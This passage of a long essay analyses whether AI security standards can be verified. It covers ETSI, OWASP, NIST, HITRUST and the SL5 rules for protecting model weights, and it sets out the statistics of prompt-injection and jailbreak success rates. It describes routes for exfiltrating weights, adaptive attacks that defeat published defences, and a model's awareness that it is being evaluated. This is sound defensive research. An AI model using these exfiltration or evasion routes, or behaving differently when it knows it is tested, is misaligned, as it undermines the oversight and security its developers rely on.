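
The one-sided provisions are still useful. An auditor who finds 30 unlisted servers has learned something important about a company, even though one who finds none can't certify that the list is complete. But the provisions that allow the firmest verdicts mostly concern things a company does, such as publishing a file or sending a notice, while those about whether attackers can break the system allow the weakest. So Hall's description seems fair for a good part of the standard. Cadzow says in the announcement by ETSI (2026) that the work behind the standard allows organisations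 "full confidence" in the resilience and security of AI systems. That is harder to defend, because a company could get the best available verdict on every row of the table and still have a system that a competent attacker could quickly break.

### The companion document, TS 104 216

TS 104 216, the companion document on conformance assessment, could fix many of these problems by supplying the missing decision rules. The introduction to EN 304 223 describes it in the present tense as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. But *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British trade association techUK, still described it as in development in January 2026, a month after ETSI published the standard. Companies therefore had the standard before they had an agreed way to show that they conformed to it.

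EN 304 223 lists TS 104 216 among its informative references, which "are not required for conformance". A company could therefore assess itself by another method and still claim to meet EN 304 223, so publishing TS 104 216 would not by itself settle disputes about what conformity means. A customer who wants comparable results would have to name both documents in the contract.

The type of document also determines whether it can set binding requirements. TS 104 216 is a technical specification, so it may contain binding "shall" statements. ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128, is a technical report, and ETSI requires technical reports to be entirely informative. It can give examples of good practice but can't set criteria that a system must meet. The same rule will apply to TR 104 159, a planned report on generative AI. According to ETSI's announcement, that report will deliver "more prescriptive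 specifications" where necessary, which seems to conflict with the rule.

A separate specification, TS 104 008, covers systems that change after release. ETSI (2026) says an audit at a single point in time is no longer sufficient for AI, and presents the specification as a method for automated, ongoing conformity assessment. This addresses a real weakness of certificates, but a program can run a check only after somebody has written the rule. A program could recompute a company's hashes every night, but before it could check whether the company's protections are proportionate, somebody would have to replace "proportionate" with conditions it can evaluate.

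### What ETSI did for consumer devices

ETSI has faced this problem before with EN 303 645, its baseline standard for internet-connected consumer devices such as smart speakers and cameras. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes the standard as focused on outcomes, with manufacturers free to choose the security measures that suit their products. ETSI supplemented it with TS 103 701, a specification for assessing devices against the baseline. The Forum quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying that the specification "ensures that test results are comparable".

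TS 103 701 makes required outcomes testable by having the manufacturer declare which provisions the device meets and explain how. The test laboratory then checks whether the explanation satisfies each provision and whether the device matches it. If the device comes with a password, for instance, the manufacturer has to describe how it generates passwords. The laboratory considers whether that method would make them easy to guess, then checks whether the device behaves as described.

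The same procedure would improve much of EN 304 223. An operator could declare which actions it logs and how long it keeps the logs, and an assessor could perform some of those actions and check that they appear in the logs. An inventory could come with a written definition of what counts as an asset. A list of the system's functions, written before the audit, would make it much harder to justify an unnecessary permission afterwards.

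It would help less with the "withstand" provision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the consumer standard aims to protect devices against elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, such as easily guessable passwords. Engineers broadly agree on what makes a password hard to guess, so a laboratory can judge the manufacturer's explanation before testing anything. They have no comparable agreement on what makes a chatbot resist prompt injection. Even if a developer described its filters at length, the assessor would still have to attack the system to find out whether it resists.

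### A standard designed to be testable

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, tried to make its standard testable from the start. Version 1.0 of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and its guiding principle is that each should be "verifiable, testable, and implementable". A companion wiki lists audit steps, evidence to collect, and open research questions for every requirement. The text of EN 304 223 contains no comparable material.

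OWASP made it easier to keep AISVS testable by excluding governance and risk assessment methods, because other frameworks cover them. AISVS sorts its requirements into three levels. Level 1 contains essential safeguards for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for systems that need defences against sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems, but each organisation chooses its own target. Customers therefore learn little from a claim of AISVS compliance unless it includes the level.

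The company should also give the version, since identifiers may change between releases. OWASP recommends references such as v1.0-C9.4.3, which refers to the third requirement in the fourth section of chapter 9 in version 1.0. That requirement reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys or tokens an AI agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. Rotating them means replacing them, so that a stolen one stops working.

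An auditor can easily check this requirement by listing the agents' credentials and comparing their dates of issue with the schedule, and two competent auditors would reach the same answer.

A requirement to replace credentials on a defined schedule lets the company choose the schedule. A company that replaces its credentials every 24 hours and one that does so every five years both pass if they keep to their schedules. If a thief steals a credential at a random moment, it will keep working for an average of 12 hours under the daily schedule and two and a half years under the five-year one. The requirement may even favour the careless company, because a daily schedule has far more deadlines to miss.

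OWASP could reasonably reply that the right interval depends on the risk, and that AISVS leaves risk assessment to other frameworks. A short interval makes sense for an agent that can move money, but may be a waste of effort for one that reads public weather data. But this means a customer has to ask for the schedule as well as the result.

The same problem can arise with resistance to attack. Chapter 11 of AISVS covers adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep working properly when someone attacks it with crafted inputs. A hypothetical requirement might have an auditor verify that the developer tests the model against a documented set of attacks before each release, and that the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim) stays below the developer's documented limit. The auditor can check this from the test records, which makes it much easier to test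 than a requirement to "withstand" attacks. But the developer chooses both the attacks and the limit, and so determines how demanding the test is. A developer that sets its limit at 40% and uses a list of well-known old attacks will pass more easily than one that sets it at 1% and hires skilled people to invent new ones.

### Who fills in the blank?

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue formally leaves such choices to organisations by including marked blanks, for organisation-defined parameters, in many of its entries. One entry limits how many consecutive failed logins a user may make within a given period, but leaves both the number and the period blank. Another leaves organisations to set how often they change passwords and other credentials, much like OWASP's "defined schedule".

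There are good reasons to leave these values blank. A limit of three failed logins might suit a bank but lock a nurse out of patient records during an emergency. A single number would be too strict for some organisations and too loose for others, and committees would probably choose one that inconvenienced few of their members.

A parameter that each organisation must fill in is also better than a vague word. ETSI requires organisations to ensure that the AI security content of their training is "regularly reviewed" (5.1.1-1), but an auditor can't tell whether a last review 18 months ago counts as regular. With a parameter, the organisation would have to write down an interval such as "every 12 months", and 18 months would then be a fail. Readers could also see the interval and object to it. ETSI comes closer to a parameter in provision 5.1.3-1.3, which has operators choose controls in line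 with their "corporate risk tolerance", but it doesn't require them to state that tolerance as a number.

Someone other than the audited organisation can set the values that a requirement leaves blank. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, set many of them in its baselines built on SP 800-53, including a requirement to scan for vulnerabilities at least monthly. A customer can do the same in a contract. This keeps the catalogue flexible but gives the choice to someone who would be harmed by a weak value.

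NIST began adapting the catalogue to AI with COSAiS, its project on control overlays for securing AI systems. An overlay selects entries from SP 800-53 and adjusts them for a particular kind of system or use. NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

An overlay can also fill in parameters, which is probably the most useful thing to look for in one. If an overlay for agents capped credential lifetimes at 24 hours, the company with the five-year schedule would fail. If it left the interval blank, each company would still choose its own, and an auditor could only check that the company had followed it.

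### Scores instead of verdicts

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' information security, introduced a certification for AI systems in late 2024. It gives scores where ETSI's provisions call for a pass or a fail. In its most thorough assessment, called r2, an assessor can rate each requirement on five aspects:

- whether the company has a policy (15 points);
- whether it has a procedure for carrying out the policy (20 points);
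- whether it has implemented the requirement (40 points);
- whether it measures how well the implementation works (10 points);
- whether it manages the problems that the measurements reveal (15 points).

For each aspect, the assessor awards 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the points. The assessor uses the same kind of scoring for AI requirements that a company adds to an r2 assessment.

Suppose a company is required to filter the inputs to its models. The assessor awards 15 points for a complete policy, 20 for a complete procedure, and only 20 of a possible 40 for implementation because many of the models have no filter. The company gets no points for measurement or management, so its score is 55. r2 certification requires an average of at least 62 in each subject area. A score of 55 is too low by itself, but a 75 on another requirement in the same area would raise the average of the two to 65.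 HITRUST can demand a plan to correct the weakness and still issue the certificate.

Unlike a pass or fail result, scores distinguish a company that has only written a policy from one that follows it. A customer who reads the full report can also see which requirements scored badly. The certificate alone doesn't show this, and it doesn't establish that the company met every requirement, although many customers would assume it does. Because documents alone can earn 35 of the 100 points, a company can make substantial progress towards the threshold without changing any of its systems.

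### Rewriting the "withstand" provision

A verifiable version of provision 5.1.2-2 has to cover adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, the three things ETSI wants a system to withstand. It could build on the ten-day attack test and run roughly as follows. The numbers are only illustrations, and a committee would have to debate each one.

1. Before releasing an AI system, and after any change to its model, system prompt or permissions, the operator shall have an outside team test it in the configuration that customers will use. The operator shall first add 100 invented customer records to the system.
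2. Four testers with an ordinary customer account shall spend ten working days trying to obtain an invented record, or to make the system take an action that its written list of permissions forbids. They may use any method available through the account. A single success is a fail.
3. The testers shall send the system 10,000 malformed inputs from a generator that the conformance document names. The system fails if it takes a forbidden action or stops responding for more than 60 seconds.
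4. The testers shall switch off the model without warning. The system fails if it doesn't tell users within 60 seconds or if it carries out any unfinished action.
5. The testers shall record every input, output and action. If part of the record is missing, the operator may not claim a pass.

The invented records make a leak easy to recognise without exposing real data. The testers keep the record because the operator has an interest in the result. Two auditors who read the same complete record should reach the same verdict, so the new version meets the definition of a verifiable requirement. It is also much longer than the original and much more expensive to meet, especially for an operator that changes its system prompt every week.

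The new version also covers less than the original. ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, so the original provision applies to it. In the new version, testers use a customer account after the system has been trained, so they would find poisoned data only if they happened to trigger its effects. ETSI would need a separate requirement for poisoning, perhaps based on records of where the training data came from. The new version also counts only leaked records and forbidden actions as successful attacks, so an attacker who made the system give customers dangerously wrong advice would not change the test result.

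The original provision requires developers and operators to *design* their systems to withstand attacks, while the new one covers only how the finished system performs. An operator could meet the new one by adding a filter that blocks the tricks testers usually try, without fixing a weak design. Changing the testers from one audit to the next would make this harder, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

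The numbers will also go out of date. Ten days of work by four people may be a serious attack today and a trivial one in a few years, when attackers have better AI systems to help them. The word "withstand" never needs updating, because it covers whatever attackers can do at the time. This makes the original requirement impossible to verify, but useful to a customer after a break-in. If an attacker uses a method nobody anticipated, the customer can argue that the system didn't withstand it, whereas under the new version the operator can show that the system passed the test.

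ETSI could keep both the original sentence and the test by making the sentence a recommendation ("should") and the test a requirement ("shall"). Auditors would then report only on the test, and the standard would still state the broader aim for operators. But a customer harmed by an attack outside the test could rely only on the recommendation, so a buyer concerned about such attacks would need to negotiate a stronger promise in the contract.

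## What can be verified about the protection of model weights?

ETSI's "withstand" provision names no attacker. The best-known scheme for protecting model weights starts with one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and each level names the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random
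- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target
- SL3: crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees
- SL4: most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, the best of which can mount more than 100 a year
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority

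The definition of the highest security level, SL5, is worded more weakly than the others. A system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them.

No test could settle whether a system meets that last definition. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard built on RAND's top level, compares such an operation to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. An auditor can't hire that team, and a cheaper one wouldn't know its methods. Waiting for a theft doesn't help much either. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that has noticed nothing may already have lost its weights. Even a proven theft wouldn't refute the claim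 that a system meets the definition, because the definition covers only most operations and a plausible claim can still be wrong.

Experts disagree too much for their judgement to fill the gap. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND also lists security measures for each level. It asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights were for each class of attacker. It generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level where the attack scored above 1. An inspector can check whether a company has many of these measures, but nobody can verify that a company with all the measures for a level will stop the attackers at that level. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime",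 and it wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

### What an inspector could check under the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. They released version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026, and the web edition was still at that version after an update on 4 June (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). Thiergart's team is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of the research programme MATS.

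The standard is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. It covers only work that companies must begin years ahead, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip designs, so a company that met every requirement would still need many other controls to reach SL5.

Under the standard, the weights stay in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated parts of a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. All the equipment sits in Red Zones, which are physically hardened areas. Several of the requirements are easy to inspect:

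| Requirement | Possible check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At least two network encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, on each link between facilities | Trace the cables and identify who made each device | Whether both makers used the same flawed component |
| FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation for those encryptors | Look up the validation certificate and match it to the device and its software version | Whether Level 3 is enough against a state |
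| Two authorised people present in a Red Zone at all times | Work out from the door records who was inside at each moment | Whether the two could see what each other was doing |
| AI chips in Weight Enclaves run only signed code | Try to run unsigned and wrongly signed code | Whether the signed code is safe |
| Racks that weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels | Transmit inside the rack and measure outside it | Whether a weaker shield would do |

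FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for equipment that encrypts data, and Level 3 is the second highest of its four levels. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the requirement, aren't sure that Level 3 is high enough. They list as an open question whether companies need encryptors that the National Security Agency has certified, which only the government and its contractors can get. They also ask whether any number of encryptors could secure a long-distance link against a state. An inspector can confirm that a company has installed the required encryptors in the required order, but that may not be enough to protect the weights.

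The two-person rule is hard to check. The standard bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones, so an inspector may have no footage. The door records should be fairly reliable, because every entrance must have a vestibule with interlocking doors that admits only authorised people. The company fails if the records show somebody alone inside for ten minutes, but records that always show two people don't prove that it followed the rule, because the two may have been in different rooms.

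The control on signed code, SI-7(15), combines an easy requirement with a very hard one. An inspector can quickly check whether a chip rejects unsigned code. But the company must also ensure that an attacker who has taken over the host computer can't use *approved* code to extract the weights. Such an attacker might leak them by running small, approved operations in an order nobody intended, even if no single operation would leak them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware (its built-in software) enforce an approved order, or merging operations into larger, verified units. They also leave open whether either approach is feasible for training and running real models.

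### Remote attestation

A data centre may hold tens of thousands of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, and no inspector can take them all apart. The standard therefore requires remote attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of its identity and the software it started with, and somebody elsewhere checks that evidence. A typical design works like this:

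1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the chip starts, it computes a hash of each piece of firmware before running it, and stores the hashes in protected memory.
3. The verifier, who might be an auditor or the owner of the weights, sends the chip a random number. This prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key and sends them back.
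5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware.
6. If everything matches, the verifier releases the sensitive data, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

A successful check proves that something with access to that chip's secret key signed those hashes after receiving the random number. To conclude that a genuine chip started with approved firmware, the verifier must assume that nobody has extracted the key, that the start-up code measured the firmware correctly, and that nobody tampered with the chip before delivery.

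Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They require manufacturers to use anti-tampering technology and buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting them, but they don't set a sample size. Testing a sample is a good way to find a fault that all the chips share, but it can easily miss sabotage of a few. If an attacker altered 3 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would miss all three about 97% of the time. Even if the sample included an altered chip, the tests might not reveal the backdoor.

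Attestation also has the same limit as the published hashes of model files, because a hash identifies the firmware but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. The evidence covers only the chips that a verifier checks, so it can't rule out a copy of the weights on another server.

Commercial chips did not yet meet the standard in March 2026. Their suppliers excluded physical attacks from their threat models, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area of the host's processor for safeguards that the standard wants the accelerator itself to control. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was a strategic next step. It was still on the to-do list two years later, when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*,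 asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needed. Confidential computing came fourth, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits, as the paper discloses.)

### The cap on outbound bandwidth

NIST's control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information", or stop anyone from smuggling data out. As written, this is about as hard to verify as ETSI's "withstand" provision. Thiergart and colleagues make the requirement much more concrete by calling for a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Hardware on the outbound connection enforces the limit, so even an attacker who controls all the software inside the enclave can't send data out faster.

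A cap on the data leaving a data centre is attractive because it doesn't depend on the method of attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Like a proof in cryptography, this argument covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided that its assumptions hold.

The standard gives no figures, so this calculation is illustrative. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. A thief using all of a connection capped at 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy them. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut this to about 23 days. The last column shows how much legitimate output the same cap allows, assuming six characters a word and no compression.

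| Cap per second | Time to steal 1 terabyte | Time if compressed fourfold | English text per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 21 million words |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 23 days | 21,000 words |
| 20 kilobits | 12.7 years | 3.2 years | 400 words |

The attackers in the standard's threat model spend years on an operation, so a cap of 1 megabit per second, which would make the theft take 93 days, mainly gives the company time to notice. But under the standard, the cap is supposed to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". For a model of this size, that would take a cap closer to 20 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem of the mid-1990s. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outbound data, but it claims only that such limits make large-scale theft costly or detectable.

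Experts disagree about whether a company could work with so tight a cap. Some of RAND's experts considered limits on output incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a company that compresses its models' answers can work with a lower cap. Thieves can also compress the weights, so an auditor who relies on today's compression methods may overestimate how long a theft would take. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends limiting transfers between servers inside the data centre as a further defence.

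An auditor can test a cap on outbound data by sending data out as fast as possible and measuring how much arrives. Passing this test leaves several other questions unresolved.

The most important detail is the threshold for the bandwidth limit. Thiergart and colleagues say that the limit should make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but they don't say how long that is or who has to accept it. They list specific thresholds among their open questions, so for now the limit is in effect an organisation-defined parameter, which each company sets for itself. A company could set a limit of 1 gigabit per second, pass the auditor's test and still have its weights stolen in an afternoon. NIST's control also requires regular exfiltration tests, but it lets the company decide how often to run them.

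The time needed to steal the weights also depends on the number of enclaves. The standard allows a company to have several, each at a different site. If two of them hold the same model and each has a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief inside both could take half the weights from each and have the full set in 46 days.

Weights can also leave a building without passing through the connection. The standard requires companies to use encrypted physical media, with "appropriate physical safeguards", for any transfer that exceeds the cap. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and a person can carry it out of a building in minutes. Encryption protects the weights only if the thief doesn't also have the key. The requirements for guards, shielding and two-person presence are meant to prevent such theft, but an auditor can't verify them nearly as precisely as the cap.

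Finally, a bandwidth cap does little to protect small secrets. Ten megabytes of source code would pass through the 1-megabit connection in 80 seconds. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some research insights. An attacker could also train an imitation of a model on its answers, without accessing the weights.

The threshold is probably the easiest of these gaps to close. Models differ in size, so a standard could set a formula instead of a single number for every company. For example, it could require that all the enclaves holding a model, sending at full speed for three years, would together release less data than the smallest useful copy of that model contains. An auditor could do the arithmetic in minutes. Agreeing on the size of the smallest useful copy would be difficult, and the figure would need to be revised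 as compression improves.

### Screening data for attacks

While the bandwidth cap limits outgoing data, the standard also has a requirement for incoming data that its authors believe nobody can currently meet. Companies must screen all outside data for adversarial content, such as poisoned training examples, before a model can read it. Under control AC-4(15), the detection systems "must resist adversarial bypass attacks". The same passage describes robust detection as an open research problem and calls the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the kind SL5 is meant to defend against.

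An auditor can still check much of the surrounding process. Incoming data has to wait in a separate staging area, and anything that fails screening has to stay in quarantine. The company must also record which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can repeat the screening when detectors improve. An auditor could submit a well-known malicious file and see whether it ends up in quarantine. That would show that the screening runs, but it would be little evidence that the screening catches files a skilled attacker has designed to evade it. Human reviewers might also miss such a file, because the control on human review covers only data that the automated systems have flagged or failed to process properly.

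This requirement is unverifiable because no method exists for checking it, and better wording would not fix that. Thiergart and colleagues list how to test and certify the detectors among their open questions, and they are uncertain whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. Until somebody develops a test, it seems wise to tell companies to isolate incoming data and invest in research, but it would be clearer to label the "resist" requirement as an aim.

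### Who accredits the building?

The standard bases its Red Zones on ICD 705, the directive for rooms where US agencies handle highly classified information. However, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, rather than the government, accredits these zones. The accreditation is therefore reliable only if that person is willing to fail a very expensive building that their employer wants to open.

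The company also appears to have some choice about which rules apply. The standard adopts only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, which depends on whether the company's priority is to prevent only the theft of weights or also sabotage and the theft of research. Two companies could therefore both declare that their buildings comply after checking them against different requirements.

Thiergart and colleagues question whether private self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation. They are also unsure whether private vetting of staff is good enough for SL5, because companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Many of the underlying facts, such as the thickness of a wall or the response time of an alarm, are easy to verify, but the standard doesn't require anyone outside the company to verify them.

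### ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers similar equipment in a very different way. It applies to the hardware and supporting software that run AI applications in data centres and at smaller sites, but doesn't specify an attacker of a given strength or limit outbound data.

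Some of its binding requirements are easy to test. A platform shall start only through a secure boot mechanism, which checks software before running it. It shall also prohibit remote access by accounts with root privilege, which gives complete control of a machine. An auditor can test this by trying to log in remotely as root. Another clause requires manufacturers to disable external physical interfaces, "e.g. JTAG ports", which engineers use for debugging. The committee presumably meant only the debugging ports, because a literal reading would also disable the network sockets, and the next requirement is for access control on the physical interface.

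Other clauses are vaguer or optional. ETSI says that a platform "should" be resilient against attacks that try to overload it, and "should" use "advanced" methods to detect anomalies. It also makes some checkable measures optional, such as verifying a model's integrity before running it. The binding part mentions remote attestation only as an example. An annex describes a procedure in which a protected component on the host checks the accelerator's measurements, but that annex is informative, so a platform can conform without it. The SL5 standard is stricter because it requires evidence that an outsider can verify without trusting the host.

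TS 104 033 also returns to the "withstand" provision in an annex, which lists four clauses that a platform should follow to meet it. Three of them, on detecting and responding to intrusions, staying resilient, and detecting attacks on a running model, contain only recommendations. The fourth requires a platform to restore a training run after a fault or an attack. An auditor could test this by interrupting a run, but the requirement concerns recovery after an attack has succeeded. A platform could ignore every recommendation about detecting attacks and still conform to the specification, so the annex does not give auditors a decision rule for "withstand".

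## What does a numerical threshold prove about resistance to attack?

ETSI's "withstand" provision needs a rule for deciding whether a system passes. A numerical threshold could supply one, but the verdict would depend heavily on which attacks the tester used. Suppose a standard required a system's attack success rate to stay under 1%. An auditor could check a test result against that limit, but the same chatbot may resist all of one tester's attacks and few of another's, and the requirement doesn't specify which attacks to use.

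### What a threshold has to specify

A threshold for resistance to attack has at least six parts. The last column fills them in for an invented email assistant.

| Part | "Attack success rate under 1%" | A complete version |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Not specified | Release 4.2 with its filters on and access to one mailbox |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | Not specified | Has read the filters' documentation and may revise each attack up to 10 times |
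| Attack set | Not specified | Attacks that outside testers write for this release |
| Measure | A rate, but "success" is undefined | Share of attacks that get a planted secret into an outgoing email |
| Number of trials | Not specified | 1,000 separately written attacks |
| Pass mark | Under 1%, but of what? | The 95% upper bound on the rate is under 1%, which allows at most 4 successes |

An AI system includes safeguards as well as a model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic states which of the two it used for each test in their system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules) might work against one but not the other.

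*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests AI agents that browse the web, is a good model for specifying the attacker. Its attacker may change a pop-up and the appearance of certain pages, but not the user's task, the agent's weights or prompt, or the defence. An adaptive attacker, who changes methods in response to the defence, may query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and see its responses. In another setting, the attacker reuses pages built against a different agent and gets no queries. A system could easily meet a 1% limit in that setting but exceed it against the adaptive attacker.

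Changing the attack set changes the failure rate even if the system stays the same. For the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI removed from a jailbreak test the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. This was sensible because those examples no longer distinguished between models. But if a model fails 10 of 1,000 examples, a rate of 1%, and the developer then removes 800 that every model passes, the same 10 failures become 5% of the remaining 200.

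The measured rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Anthropic models, counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. This rule reduces false alarms but can miss real jailbreaks. If each judge recognised 80% of real jailbreaks, and their mistakes were unrelated, four or more would agree on only 74% of them. A true jailbreak rate of 1.3% would then be measured as just under 1%.

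Finally, the pass mark has to be set before the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that there was no pass mark for a different kind of threshold, the one at which Anthropic would treat a model as posing a higher level of biological risk. Anthropic's tests showed a modest improvement over the previous model, and the company decided that the new one hadn't crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

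### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers attack a system *n* times and never succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. When *n* is large, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

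At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000. The 95% means that a system with a true failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system's rate is under 1%, which also depends on how common such systems are.

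A developer can report an attack success rate well below 1% without having enough evidence that the true rate is under 1%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of an Anthropic system card, reports a browser test of a model called Mythos Preview in which attacks succeeded in 1 of 148 cases (0.68%) without safeguards. The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3.2%. With safeguards the reported rate was 0.00%, but even zero successes in 148 cases gives an upper bound of about 2%. Both results would therefore meet a 1% limit on the observed rate but not on the upper bound.

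The attacker needs only one success and can often try many times. The next table shows how the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, grows with the number of attempts *m*.

| Success rate per attempt | Clean trials needed to support it | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
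| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A system that only just meets a limit of "under 1%" on the attack success rate per attempt will probably be broken into by an attacker who can try 100 times. To keep the chance of a break-in below 5% against an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.005%, and an auditor would need nearly 60,000 trials without a break-in to support that. Running that many trials is feasible for a computer program but not for skilled people.

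### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the attacks in the test resemble those the system will face in use. Real tests often violate all three assumptions.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how far off the simple formula can be. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries and nearly 100% by the 200th. Some of the test scenarios were probably easy to break, while others resisted almost every attempt.

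An average success rate doesn't show how vulnerability varies between tasks. If attackers can always hijack one task out of 100 and can never hijack the other 99, the average is 1%, but an attacker who finds the weak task will succeed every time.

Repeating attacks can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose testers run 10 attacks 30 times each, for 300 trials. If every repeat gives the same result as the first, the test is only as informative as 10 trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. A standard should therefore count separately designed attacks.

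Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, which is impressive given that attacks on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time on a graphical interface. But many of the senders probably tried similar things, and they all attacked one assistant with one set of instructions. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against these attacks is working, which seems fair. The result doesn't show that 0.05% is the rate for Opus 4.6 in general.

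A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic's tools linked an internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The audit wasn't a test of prompt injection, and the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Still, an auditor can't assume that a rate measured in a test will hold in ordinary use.

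### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The largest errors come from the choice of attacker. Many developers test their defences against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose an attack method to suit each defence, gave it plenty of computing power and used feedback to improve its attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

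Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that change the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test for AI agents, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of four detection filters, still failed 71% of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

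Other studies point the same way:

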